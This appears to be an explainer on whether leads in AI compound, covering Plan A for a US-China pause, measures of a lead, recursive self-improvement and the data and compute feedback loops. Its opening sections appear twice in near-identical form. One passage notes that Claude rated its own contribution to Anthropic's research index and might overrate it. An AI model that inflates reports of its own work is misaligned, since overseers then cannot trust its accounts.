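# Do early leads in AI last, and what does the answer mean for arms control?

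## What an AI lead is and what arms control would ask of it

A lead in artificial intelligence (AI) is how far one country's or company's best AI systems are ahead of a rival's. Some people who study the competition between the United States and China expect the leading country to pull further ahead, because better AI helps it build better AI. Others expect the country behind to catch up, because ideas and methods spread. Suppose the United States is six months ahead of China, and a diplomat proposes an arms control agreement under which both countries would stop developing stronger systems for a few years. Whether either government should accept depends partly on how much of an advantage a six-month lead gives, and on whether that lead would grow or shrink without the agreement.

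One detailed proposal of this kind is Plan A, from a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project. *Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist Gan (2026), summarises the plan. The United States and China would agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability in every field). They would pause development in 2035, with AI at the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. During the pause, each side would declare its computing hardware, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and developers would train models only in audited clusters of machines.

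### What goes into a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given date. Today's models are neural networks, programs that pass information through many layers of computation. Their behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Developers set the weights through training rather than by hand. They show the network examples, or let it attempt tasks and score the results, and an automatic procedure adjusts the weights a little at a time to improve performance.

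Training an AI model requires data (examples and tasks), compute (chips, data centres and electricity), algorithms (the methods that determine how much capability a given amount of compute yields) and talent (the researchers and engineers who find those methods and keep very large clusters working). Compute has grown the most visibly. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company OpenAI, puts the compute behind today's largest models at more than ten billion times that of the largest models of 2010, and describes a steady improvement in performance over that period.

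Once training ends, the developer has a file of weights and can run as many copies of the model as its chips allow. Running a model to answer questions or carry out tasks is called inference. Inference used to matter less to who was ahead, but in the autumn of 2024 developers found that a model does much better on many difficult problems when it spends more computing on reasoning before it answers. As Pruet and colleagues point out, this makes it harder to know what a model can do, since a task that looks impossible with little computing may become possible with more. It also means that a country can be far ahead of another with an equally good model if it has many more chips to run its model on.

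Gan divides a laboratory's compute between serving customers, research that produces stronger models, and research that makes models safer. The same chips serve all three purposes. A pause in development would therefore leave most of them in place and in use, and their number would keep growing unless the agreement also limited chips.

Some developers keep their models' weights on their own servers and sell access. Others publish the weights, and anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify these open-weights models. Whoever obtains a model's weights gets the result of the training without paying for it, but doesn't get the data, methods or staff that produced the weights. *Against racing to AGI* points out that a rival could catch up by stealing a leader's weights, if it had the skill to use the model and improve it further.

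## What an AI lead is and what arms control would ask of it

A lead in artificial intelligence (AI) is how far one country's or company's best AI systems are ahead of a rival's. People who study the competition between the United States and China disagree about how such a lead changes over time. Some expect the leading country to pull further ahead, because better AI helps it build better AI. Others expect the country behind to catch up, because ideas and methods spread. Suppose the United States is six months ahead of China, and a diplomat suggests that both countries stop developing stronger systems for a few years. Whether either government should accept depends in part on how much a six-month lead is worth and how the lead would have changed without the pause.

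One detailed proposal of this kind is Plan A, from a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project. The economist Gan (2026) summarises it in *Agreements Have a Clock*. Under the plan, the United States and China would agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability in every field). They would pause development in 2035, with AI at the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. During the pause each side would declare its computing hardware, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and developers would train models only in audited clusters of machines.

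### What goes into a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given date. Current models are neural networks, programs that pass information through many layers of computation. Their behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. During training, developers show the network examples, or let it attempt tasks and score the results, and an automatic procedure gradually adjusts the weights to improve performance.

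Training needs data (examples and tasks) and compute (chips, data centres and electricity). It also needs algorithms, the methods that determine how much capability a given amount of compute produces, and talent, the researchers and engineers who find those methods and keep very large computing clusters working. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company OpenAI, puts the compute behind today's largest models at more than ten billion times that of the largest models of 2010, and describes steady improvement in performance over that period.

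Once training ends, the developer holds a file of weights and can run as many copies of the model as its chips allow. Running a model to answer questions or carry out tasks is called inference. In the autumn of 2024, a new kind of model got much better results on many difficult problems by spending more computing on reasoning before answering. Pruet and colleagues point out that this makes it harder to know what a model can do, since a task that looks impossible with little computing may become possible with more. It also means that two countries with equally good models can differ greatly in what they can do with them, if one has many more chips to run its model on.

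Gan divides a laboratory's compute among serving customers, research that produces stronger models, and research that makes models safer. The same chips serve all three purposes, so a pause in development would leave the chips in place and many of them in use. The stock of chips would also keep growing unless the agreement limited it.

Some developers keep their weights on their own servers and sell access, while others publish them. Anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify a model with published weights, which is called an open-weights model. They get the result of the training without paying for it, but they don't get the data, methods or staff that produced the weights. Theft has a similar effect. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that a rival could catch up by stealing a leader's weights, if it had the skill to use the model and improve it further.

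### Three measures of a lead

Gan distinguishes three meanings of "six months ahead". The capability gap is the difference between two programmes' ability at one date, measured on some scale. The calendar lag is the time since the leader had the ability the follower has now. The catch-up time is how long the follower would need to match the leader if the leader stopped improving.

The size of a capability gap depends on the scale used to measure it, so a few points on one test may represent a trivial difference or a large one. A calendar lag is easier to observe, at least for public models, because one can look up when the leader released a model as good as the follower's latest. Nobody can observe a catch-up time while the leader is still improving, so estimating it requires a theory of how the follower makes progress.

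In Gan's theory, the follower advances partly through its own research, at a speed *a*, and partly through diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader, which closes a fixed share *δ* of the capability gap *G* each month. The follower always has something new to copy while the leader keeps advancing, but once the leader halts, the gap narrows, less is left to copy, and the follower has to cover the last stretch mostly through its own research. If that research runs at constant speed, the catch-up time is (1/*δ*) × ln(1 + *δG*/*a*), where ln is the natural logarithm. A follower that has stayed six months behind and gets about four-fifths of its progress from diffusion would need twelve months to catch up after the halt, compared with six if all its progress came from its own research.

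The measures can also move in different directions. Gan's main example uses a scale on which 0 stands for AI that automates the engineering of machine-learning systems and 1 for AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The leader is at 0 and the follower is slightly below it. Both comply with a pause, while the compute in each country doubles every six months.

| Months into the pause | Capability gap | Calendar lag | Catch-up time |
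|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.058 | 6 months | 12 months |
| 12 | 0.058 | 18 months | 8.61 months |
| 24 | 0.058 | 30 months | 5.74 months |

The capability gap stays the same because neither side advances. The calendar lag by definition grows by a month every month, because it is the time since the leader passed the follower's present level. The catch-up time falls because of the new chips. Gan assumes that quadrupling the compute doubles the speed of research, so a follower that broke the agreement after a year would do its own research twice as fast as it could have done at the start. Over that year, the lead would hold steady by the first measure, triple by the second and shrink by more than a quarter by the third.

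Two followers with the same calendar lag can also have different catch-up times. In the same model, a follower six months behind but with as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of twelve. None of these figures is a measurement of an actual country. Gan took the six and the twelve months from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, whose figures are judgments, and chose other values for illustration. The fall in catch-up time also depends on compute growing through the pause. If the agreement froze the chips too, the catch-up time in this model would stay at twelve months.

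### Decisive strategic advantage

Knowing the size of a lead on any of these measures is not enough to know what its holder can do with it. Writers on AI call the extreme case a decisive strategic advantage, a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) quotes his definition as a level of "technological and other advantages sufficient to enable complete world domination". A country that could win a war with terrible losses, or that grew much richer than its rivals thanks to AI, would not meet this definition. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique of Bostrom, notes that governments and individual humans count as contestants in his scheme alongside computers.

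Later writers have narrowed the term "decisive strategic advantage" to make it easier to apply. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* requires an actor to have effective countermeasures against every possible move by its opponents. The blogger pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, requires that an actor be able to stop all others from developing stronger technology than its own while it continues to advance, and that it plausibly have the political will to do so. Bostrom, by contrast, treated having an advantage as separate from being willing to use it.

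The difference is real, as pimpale's historical comparison suggests. In the early Cold War, only the United States had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them. Some senior officers argued for a preventive war before the Soviet Union could catch up, but Eisenhower recoiled from the expected deaths. Under the narrower definition, an advantage that no government would use is not decisive.

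*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) defines the "dominance doctrine" as the expectation that whoever first builds superintelligence will gain a decisive strategic advantage. On this view, whether a catch-up time of twelve months is long or short depends on how soon the leader could gain that advantage.

### What arms control means

The usual definition of arms control comes from *Strategy and Arms Control*, published in 1961 by the American strategists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin. In a passage Jervis quotes in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, they say the essential feature of arms control is the recognition of a common interest and of the possibility of "cooperation even between potential enemies" in military matters. They had three aims: to avoid a war that neither side wants, to reduce the costs and risks of the arms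 competition, and to limit the violence if war comes anyway.

Even convinced cold warriors accepted that the United States and the Soviet Union had some common interests, but Jervis points out that Schelling and Halperin went further and found such interests in military policy itself, where most people saw the sharpest conflict. Their main example was surprise attack. If weapons give a large advantage to whoever strikes first, a peaceful government may attack because it fears that the other is about to. Both governments therefore gain from arrangements that remove the temptation to strike first.

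Arms control in this sense differs from disarmament, which aims at fewer weapons. *An Introduction to Arms Control* (Larsen, 2002) explains that it can even permit more of some weapons where that makes war less likely. It also doesn't require a treaty. Larsen gives the example of the presidential nuclear initiatives of 1991 and 1992, in which Washington and Moscow acted without a formal agreement. Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009) collects rival definitions from the same period as this one, and Donald Brennan's is especially useful for AI. Brennan wrote that the goal is to reduce the hazards of present armament policies by more than the risk that the controls themselves introduce. For a country that stops developing AI, much of that added risk is that the other country may secretly carry on.

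AI fits awkwardly into this tradition because it is mostly a civilian technology. Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, compare it to electricity and the internal combustion engine. They also show that states have intervened at different stages of a weapon's development and use. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty restricts access to the underlying technology, the ban on anti-personnel mines prohibits making and stockpiling them, New START capped the number of weapons, and other rules govern only what armies may do in war. Proposals for AI fall into three groups.

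- **Limits on developing capabilities** restrict how powerful AI models may become, or how fast. Plan A is an example. The restriction falls on the technology itself, including its civilian versions.
- **Limits on uses** leave the models alone and restrict what armed forces do with them. States might ban weapons that choose and attack targets without a human decision, or promise to keep AI out of the decision to launch nuclear weapons.
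- **Confidence-building measures** restrict neither the models nor their uses. They reduce the danger that one side misreads the other. The hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963 is the classic case.

Lamberth and Scharre see more promise in limits on particular uses of military AI than in a complete ban, which seems unworkable to them. They compare a ban to nineteenth-century states declaring "No industrialization". Those states did try, with mixed success, to regulate submarines, aircraft and poison gas, but they did not restrict engines or chemistry. Larsen defines arms control as any declared step by which a state enhances its security through cooperation with others, which is broad enough to include a hotline. Some writers would exclude hotlines because they leave every weapon in place.

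A lead matters more to some of these proposals than to others. A hotline does not reduce the lead. A ban on one use applies to both sides, though the leader may lose more if it was closer to fielding the weapon. A halt in development stops both the leader and the follower, so what the leader gives up depends directly on how its lead would have changed without the halt.

### What durability changes

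Which side makes the concession in a mutual halt depends on how the lead would have changed without it. If the lead would have grown, the leader gives up a larger future advantage, and the follower avoids falling further behind. If the lead would have shrunk, the leader keeps an advantage it was about to lose, and the follower gives up its chance to catch up. Each side may also misjudge which of them is making the concession.

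Durability also determines how long a country has to react to cheating, which Gan calls the response window. If the follower secretly resumes development, the leader keeps its lead only if it can discover the breach and restart its own programme before the follower catches up. In the example above, if the follower starts cheating on the first day of the pause and the leader discovers this after ten months, the leader still has two months to restart. If the follower starts a year later, it catches up after 8.61 months, so discovering the breach after ten is too late. The leader can cheat too, and the follower's window then depends on how soon it would be unable to answer the leader's renewed advance. Gan assumes this window is twelve months and does not derive the figure.

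In Gan's calibration, a follower that cheats from the first day of a 36-month pause overtakes the leader if the leader waits out the whole term. But once the leader restarts, it still reaches the top of the scale first, in month 39.6. In this case, discovering the cheating late harms the leader only if the follower can use its temporary lead while it lasts.

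## The case that leads compound because AI speeds up AI research

The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) quote the passage in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. The view that a lead in AI compounds starts from the same idea. If AI systems do the research that improves AI systems, whoever has the best systems also has the best researchers, and should improve faster than its rivals.

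Writers call the use of AI to speed up AI research "automated AI research", "recursive self-improvement" or "intelligence recursion". *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) describes a loop in which AI agents, human researchers, automated tests and data centres work together, and the gains from one cycle add to the capacity for the next. This doesn't require a single program that rewrites its own code. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, notes that some people speak of recursive self-improvement whenever AI helps to improve AI, while others keep the term for growth that is faster than exponential or fully autonomous.

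Amadori and colleagues describe the argument as its proponents make it. AI systems will eventually be able to do most or all AI research, and human expertise will then no longer limit its pace. Chips or electricity may become the limit instead, but AI could ease that too, for instance by designing faster chips. The pace will then depend on how good the best available AI is at research, so the gap between the leader and everyone else can only widen. Whoever reaches this stage first, even by a little, will end up too far ahead to catch.

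The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that if there is a rapid intelligence explosion, "a lead of mere months could be decisive", because a few months could separate roughly human-level systems from far superhuman ones. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, treats intelligence recursion as a path to a "strategic monopoly". Amadori and colleagues also quote a pitch deck in which Anthropic told investors that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up later.

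*Against racing to AGI* cites Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as one source of the intelligence-explosion idea and explains why the idea encourages racing. If AI can substantially speed up AI research, human-level AI and a decisive strategic advantage are both close, and a government that waits may not get a second chance.

### How a gap can grow while the lag stays the same

In this illustrative example, which leaves out diffusion, two programmes develop AI along the same path, and the follower reaches each point six months after the leader. If capability doubles every six months, the leader is always one doubling ahead, or twice as capable. Now suppose better AI speeds up the research, so that the first doubling takes six months but each later one takes 20% less time than the one before. The table also shows the opposite case, in which each doubling takes 20% more time.

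| When the leader completes its | Gap if every doubling takes six months | Gap if each doubling takes 20% less time | Gap if each doubling takes 20% more time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 2x | 2x | 2x |
| Fifth doubling | 2x | 4.4x | 1.4x |
| Tenth doubling | 2x | 26x | 1.1x |

In the accelerating case, the leader completes its *n*th doubling in month 30 × (1 − 0.8ⁿ), so it completes its fifth just after month 20. The follower, six months behind, has not quite completed its third by then, so the leader is a little over two doublings ahead. When the leader completes its tenth doubling, in month 27, it is nearly five doublings ahead.

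The calendar lag is six months throughout the table. The catch-up time is also six months, because a follower on the same path needs that long to reach any point at which the leader stops. Only the capability gap changes, so a follower that never falls further behind in time can still face a rival 26 times as capable.

Taken literally, the formula for the accelerating case gives infinitely many doublings before month 30. Cunningham and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" in this strict sense, for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. No real process does that, so the practical question is when the acceleration stops. Suppose it ends after the fifth doubling and each later doubling takes six months again. The follower then goes through the same burst of progress six months later, and by month 26 the gap is back to 2x. A temporary acceleration therefore widens the gap only temporarily,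 even if the follower copies nothing. Anyone who expects a permanent advantage from it must also expect the leader to do something with the gap while it is wide.

### When the feedback sustains itself

Whether doublings get faster or slower depends on two opposing effects. Better AI does more research, but each improvement may make the next one harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues combine these effects in a model of algorithmic efficiency, *A*. They define *A* so that it doubles when the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls by half. They ask what happens to the rate of improvement when *A* rises by 1% while the number of human researchers and the amount of compute stay fixed.

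They measure the response with elasticities. An elasticity of 0.5 means that a 1% rise in one quantity produces a 0.5% rise in another. The model has two channels:

total elasticity = (direct effect of *A* on further discovery) + (effect of AI capability on discovery × effect of *A* on AI capability)

If the total is above 1, progress speeds up without any more people or chips, which the paper calls self-sustaining acceleration. At exactly 1, growth is exponential. Below 1, growth slows unless developers keep adding researchers or compute. If capability rises in proportion to *A*, a total of about 1.32 means each doubling takes 20% less time than the last, and a total of about 0.74 means each takes 20% more. So a fairly modest difference in feedback strength separates a lead that grows to 26x from one that nearly disappears.

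Even with AI doing all of the research, the total in the model could be below 1 if improvements became harder to find faster than the AI researchers improved. Good's reasoning misses this possibility, because he assumed that machines able to design better machines would be enough for an explosion.

In older industries, from agriculture to semiconductors, the direct effect alone is well below 1, and steady progress has required ever more research effort. Cunningham and colleagues cite studies that reach the same conclusion about the history of software and AI algorithms, including Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). People who expect an explosion see this as a description of research done by humans. They expect the second channel, which hardly existed before AI systems could do research, to make up the difference.

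To estimate whether it does, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange the condition as a product of three numbers, which has to exceed 1.

- The return to research is how fast algorithmic efficiency grows relative to research effort. They put it at about 1, because both seem to have roughly tripled each year.
- The gain in capability from better algorithms is about 6.5 points for each unit rise in the natural logarithm of *A*. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, and assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more training compute.
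- The gain in research effort from better AI is the number they lack. For the product to exceed 1, it has to be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15.

In other words, each extra point on the index would have to add 15% to research effort. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above its predecessor, Opus 4.7. By this estimate, Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15% more productive.

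The paper estimates the actual figure from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high and conclude that the feedback was not strong enough to sustain itself over this period.

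This is weaker evidence than the two percentages suggest, because the threshold is as uncertain as the estimate. The threshold is based on a yearly tripling of algorithmic efficiency, a figure from a 2024 study of one stage of training. The paper also lists a 2026 estimate for the whole process, which is tenfold a year. If only that figure is changed, the threshold falls to about 7%, and 9% would be enough. Faster growth in research effort would raise the threshold, and there are signs of that too. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and the researchers expect the gain per point to be rising. Two of them write in a METR note that they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

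### What AI did inside the laboratories in 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. The figure is based on a scale from the research group Epoch AI, which Raj explains in *AI is now building AI*. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without a human. At AL3 the AI does large pieces of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or higher, and none was at AL5.

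Anthropic based the index on internal records, including Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*. Anthropic says in its post on the index that its models made the ratings. If Claude overrates its own contribution, the figure is too high, and outsiders have no independent measurement to check it against. The index also measures who does the work and how closely people supervise it, not how quickly the research advances.

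OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published the same month, announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Before June, OpenAI's agents had run for less time in total than the staff of its research organisation worked. By mid-August, they were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work there. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* cautions that the figure shows how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

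OpenAI's other measurements give a better idea of what the agents do. It used an AI classifier to judge whether they succeeded at researchers' tasks, and success rates generally rose between January and July. But people had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning. Each active experimenter ran more experiments than before, but OpenAI notes that it also had more compute, so one can't attribute all of the increase to the agents.

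Surveys of researchers address speed more directly, but their results vary widely. Besides the fourfold gain at Anthropic, Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 METR survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. People are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. A 2025 study found that AI made experienced programmers less productive, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an assessment of one of Anthropic's risk reports, cites METR's own research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys.

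Anthropic tested judgment, which many people expect to be the hardest part of research to automate, by comparing the decisions of human researchers with those of its models at points in AI research projects. Cunningham and colleagues report that Claude models released in 2025 did better than the humans 50% of the time, and that by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time. This matters because poor judgment by AI is one of the things that could keep humans involved in research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* nonetheless says that AI cannot yet fully design and develop its own successor, and that reaching that point isn't inevitable.

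*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* warns against inferring a sustained loop from AI's growing participation in research, and the evidence from both companies is mostly of such participation. But the loop doesn't need full automation to affect a lead. METR criticised Anthropic's risk report for overlooking the possibility that research speeds up substantially before AI can do all of it.

### What could slow the loop

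The slow steps in a process limit how fast the whole process can go. Suppose AI makes three-quarters of the work of research ten times faster and leaves the rest unchanged. The whole process becomes only about three times faster, and even infinitely fast AI would make it at most four times faster. Engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes how, at Anthropic, Claude produced so much code that human review became the constraint.

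The usual reply is that companies will automate the next slow step too. Some evidence supports this. Several teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours to help researchers fix problems with their experiments. Attendance fell in 2026 as agents took over much of this work, and one team stopped holding them. How far companies can take this depends on whether any essential step is too hard to automate.

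#### Experiments and compute

Experiments may be such a step. To find out whether a new training method works, researchers usually have to train a model with it, which takes chips and time no matter how clever they are. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 90% of its research compute on experiments and 10% on final training runs. If a company had a million excellent AI researchers but no more chips than it has now, most of their ideas would have to wait to be tested.

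How much this matters depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. With better judgment, researchers can skip experiments that would have failed, or learn as much from smaller ones. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate this in 2025 from changes in the relative prices of labour and compute, but their results were inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories could find out by giving teams random amounts of labour and compute, but this would be expensive. It would be cheaper to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

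In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its model Astra for security reasons. In the following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models in the training work it analysed fell by a further 59.2%, but increased allocation to other models made up for about 85% of the drop. One would expect such quick reuse if researchers had more experiments to run than chips to run them on, so the episode is a small sign of how much they value compute.

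Another objection is that better algorithms may be useful only with more compute. Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found that algorithmic progress has been much faster for large models than for small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme case with the formula *C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, where *C* is capability, *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is training compute. With *T* fixed, better algorithms raise capability only until *A* equals *T*. After that, even perfect automated researchers can't raise it further without more data centres.

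They also offer an explanation that is more favorable to the compounding view. Developers have had growing amounts of compute for years, so they have looked for methods that work well at large scale and have had little reason to look for ones that would get more from a fixed supply. If chips became scarce and AI researchers plentiful, developers might find such methods. We can't tell from the historical record whether they would, because AI companies have never had to work for long with a fixed supply of chips.

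#### Limits on what the loop improves

AI may also be much better at some kinds of research than at others. Agents do best at work whose results they can check quickly, such as making code run faster. But code that already uses half of what a chip can do can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect such work to produce "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates until the parts that AI can't improve hold back the rest. A lead would then grow and shrink, much as in the version of the example where the gap reached 4.4x and then fell back to 2x.

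AI might also get rapidly better at AI research without getting much better at other things. The loop only requires systems that are good at finding better algorithms. Capability in the wider economy may depend on data from messier work, and faster algorithms don't supply that data. A leader could then be far ahead on research benchmarks but much less so in the capabilities a rival government fears. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one, but they point out that it might spill over into other areas if, for instance, a narrow system discovered how to make models learn from very little data.

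*Lossy self-improvement* predicts that these kinds of friction will make progress look more linear than exponential in hindsight. It accepts that AI models will become central to their own development and that large social changes will follow. But the more agents and compute a company puts on a problem, the more of the work is wasted or duplicated. Anthropic also considered a future in which progress levels off, because of shortages of energy and chips or for other reasons. According to The Decoder, it thought this unlikely because it had seen no sign of flattening so far.

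### How six months compares with the length of the transition

Forecasts differ about as much as the arguments do. In a METR study published in August 2025, experts gave a median 20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute (compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would triple by 2029, and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, gave 8%. Both forecasts predate the evidence from 2026. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. His forecast answers a different question, because an AI could build its successor and still not work much faster than people.

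The value of a short lead depends heavily on how long any acceleration takes. Davidson estimated in 2023 how long it would take to go from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* gives his median as 2.9 years, with an 80% confidence interval from 0.8 to 12.5 years. A six-month lag is about a sixth of the median. At the short end of the interval, it is more than half of the transition, so the leader would be most of the way to full automation by the time the follower started. At the long end, it is 4% of the transition, and the two countries would go through nearly all of it at the same time.

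## The case that leads compound through data, computing power and talent

A lead could also grow even if AI does no research. The company with the best model tends to attract the most users, the most revenue and the best researchers, all of which help it build the next model. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Closing Window to Win, Part I* applies this reasoning to countries. If a country's firms win the world's AI markets, they will have more revenue to spend on chips and algorithms, and more data to learn from. But the memo also calls the American lead "fragile". If China learned to make enough good chips, Chinese firms could win those markets instead, and the same feedback would then favour China.

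### Data

When someone uses an AI model, the developer can record the request, the answer and what the user did next. A programmer who asks for code, for example, may accept it, edit it or throw it away. The developer can use these records to train the next version. If the product improves, more people use it and the developer gets more records. Agents, which carry out tasks with many steps, can produce especially useful records because the outcome, such as whether a program runs or crashes, often shows whether they succeeded.

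For this loop to widen a lead, extra data has to keep improving the model. It does, but by less and less. In experiments, a model's error falls with the amount of data roughly according to a power law, which researchers call a scaling law:

error = *E* + *B* / *D*^*β*

Here *D* is the amount of data, *E* is the error that no amount of data removes, and *B* and *β* are constants that researchers fit to the results. The exponent *β* determines how quickly the returns diminish. If *β* is 0.3, a tenfold increase in data halves the part of the error that data can remove, and halving it again takes another tenfold increase.

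Suppose the leader always has ten times as much data as the follower, *E* is zero, and the error is the chance that an agent makes a fatal mistake at each step of a task. These numbers are only illustrative, since scaling laws for language models usually predict how well a model guesses the next word.

| Units of data (follower, leader) | Error per step (follower, leader) | Chance of finishing a 100-step task (follower, leader) |
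|---|---|---|
| 1, 10 | 4%, 2% | 1.7%, 13.3% |
| 10, 100 | 2%, 1% | 13.3%, 36.6% |
| 100, 1,000 | 1%, 0.5% | 36.6%, 60.6% |

The gap in finished tasks, which are what customers pay for, grows from about 12 percentage points to 24, even though the gap in the error rate halves from each row to the next. That halving is the usual reason for doubting that data can sustain a lead. The gap in finished tasks shrinks only later. With another ten times as much data each, the leader would finish 78% of the tasks and the follower 61%. The data loop can therefore widen a lead for a while despite diminishing returns, especially in work that takes many steps.

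A bigger problem for the loop is that the follower may not stay ten times behind. It can pay people to write examples, generate practice tasks by computer, or collect records from its own customers, and Chinese companies have a very large home market to collect from. The follower can also train on the outputs of the leader's model, which is called distillation. The leader, meanwhile, can't always train on its customers' data, because many businesses forbid it.

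The number of people using a model can also be a poor guide to how much data its developer gets. Michael Horowitz notes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) that Chinese models have more downloads than American ones on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. These downloads help Chinese AI spread, but people who run a model on their own machines needn't send any data back to its developer.

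The Foundation for American Innovation expects "data moats and network effects" to give the first sellers a lasting advantage, but it doesn't measure either. Its evidence is about the cost of switching suppliers. When Britain banned the Chinese company Huawei's equipment from its 5G networks in 2020, the change cost $650 million and was due to take seven years. This comparison fits data centres and government software better than models. A company that uses a model over the internet can often replace it with a rival's in days, and the rival then gets the company's data.

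Data from war is harder for a rival to replace. A drone searching for a camouflaged vehicle while the enemy jams its radio needs examples of both the vehicle and the jamming. Nobody can collect these from the internet, and the army that records them has good reasons not to sell them. A rival can hold exercises, spy, or ask an ally at war for its recordings, but it would still have less to learn from than an army with its own systems in the war.

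This advantage goes to whoever is fighting, which needn't be the country with the best frontier models. It loses value whenever the enemy changes its equipment or tactics, because the old recordings show conditions that no longer exist. An army also stops collecting new recordings when it stops fighting, so its lead may not last long into peacetime.

### Compute

The compute loop starts when a company sells access to its models and spends the revenue on chips. More chips let it train a better model and run more copies of it, which brings in more revenue. Investors speed this up by paying for chips before the revenue arrives.

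The first part of the loop seems to be working. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that rising revenue and funding have let OpenAI and Anthropic increase their compute faster than the world as a whole. It puts capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year. Chinese companies have much less income to reinvest. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

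A government can make up for some of this by paying for chips that sales would not support. In May 2024 China set up its third chip industry fund, worth $47.5 billion, but that is only about a twentieth of what the world now invests in AI each year.

The supply of chips also limits this loop. OpenAI and Anthropic have grown faster than the world's supply of chips by taking a larger share of it, which they can't do indefinitely. Epoch AI thinks the top laboratories may, within a few years, use so much of the supply that they can grow only as fast as total production. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Once the laboratories reach that limit, extra revenue would mostly raise the price of chips until the factories expanded.

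#### Who has the chips

Epoch AI estimates from customs records that since 2022 the United States has received 72% of the world's AI compute and China about 10%, including chips China makes itself. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*.

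Neither figure shows who uses the chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that many large systems are available remotely, so a company can rent computing power in another country. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* excludes rented compute and smuggled chips from its totals for Chinese owners. Chinese developers can therefore probably use more computing power than the chips inside China provide, though American companies also own chips abroad.

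#### Controls on making chips

Export controls add to the advantage the United States gets from revenue. Since 2022 it has restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China, and it also restricts the machines and components China would need to make its own. In October 2023 it extended the controls to more types of chipmaking equipment and to 21 more countries, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* describes.

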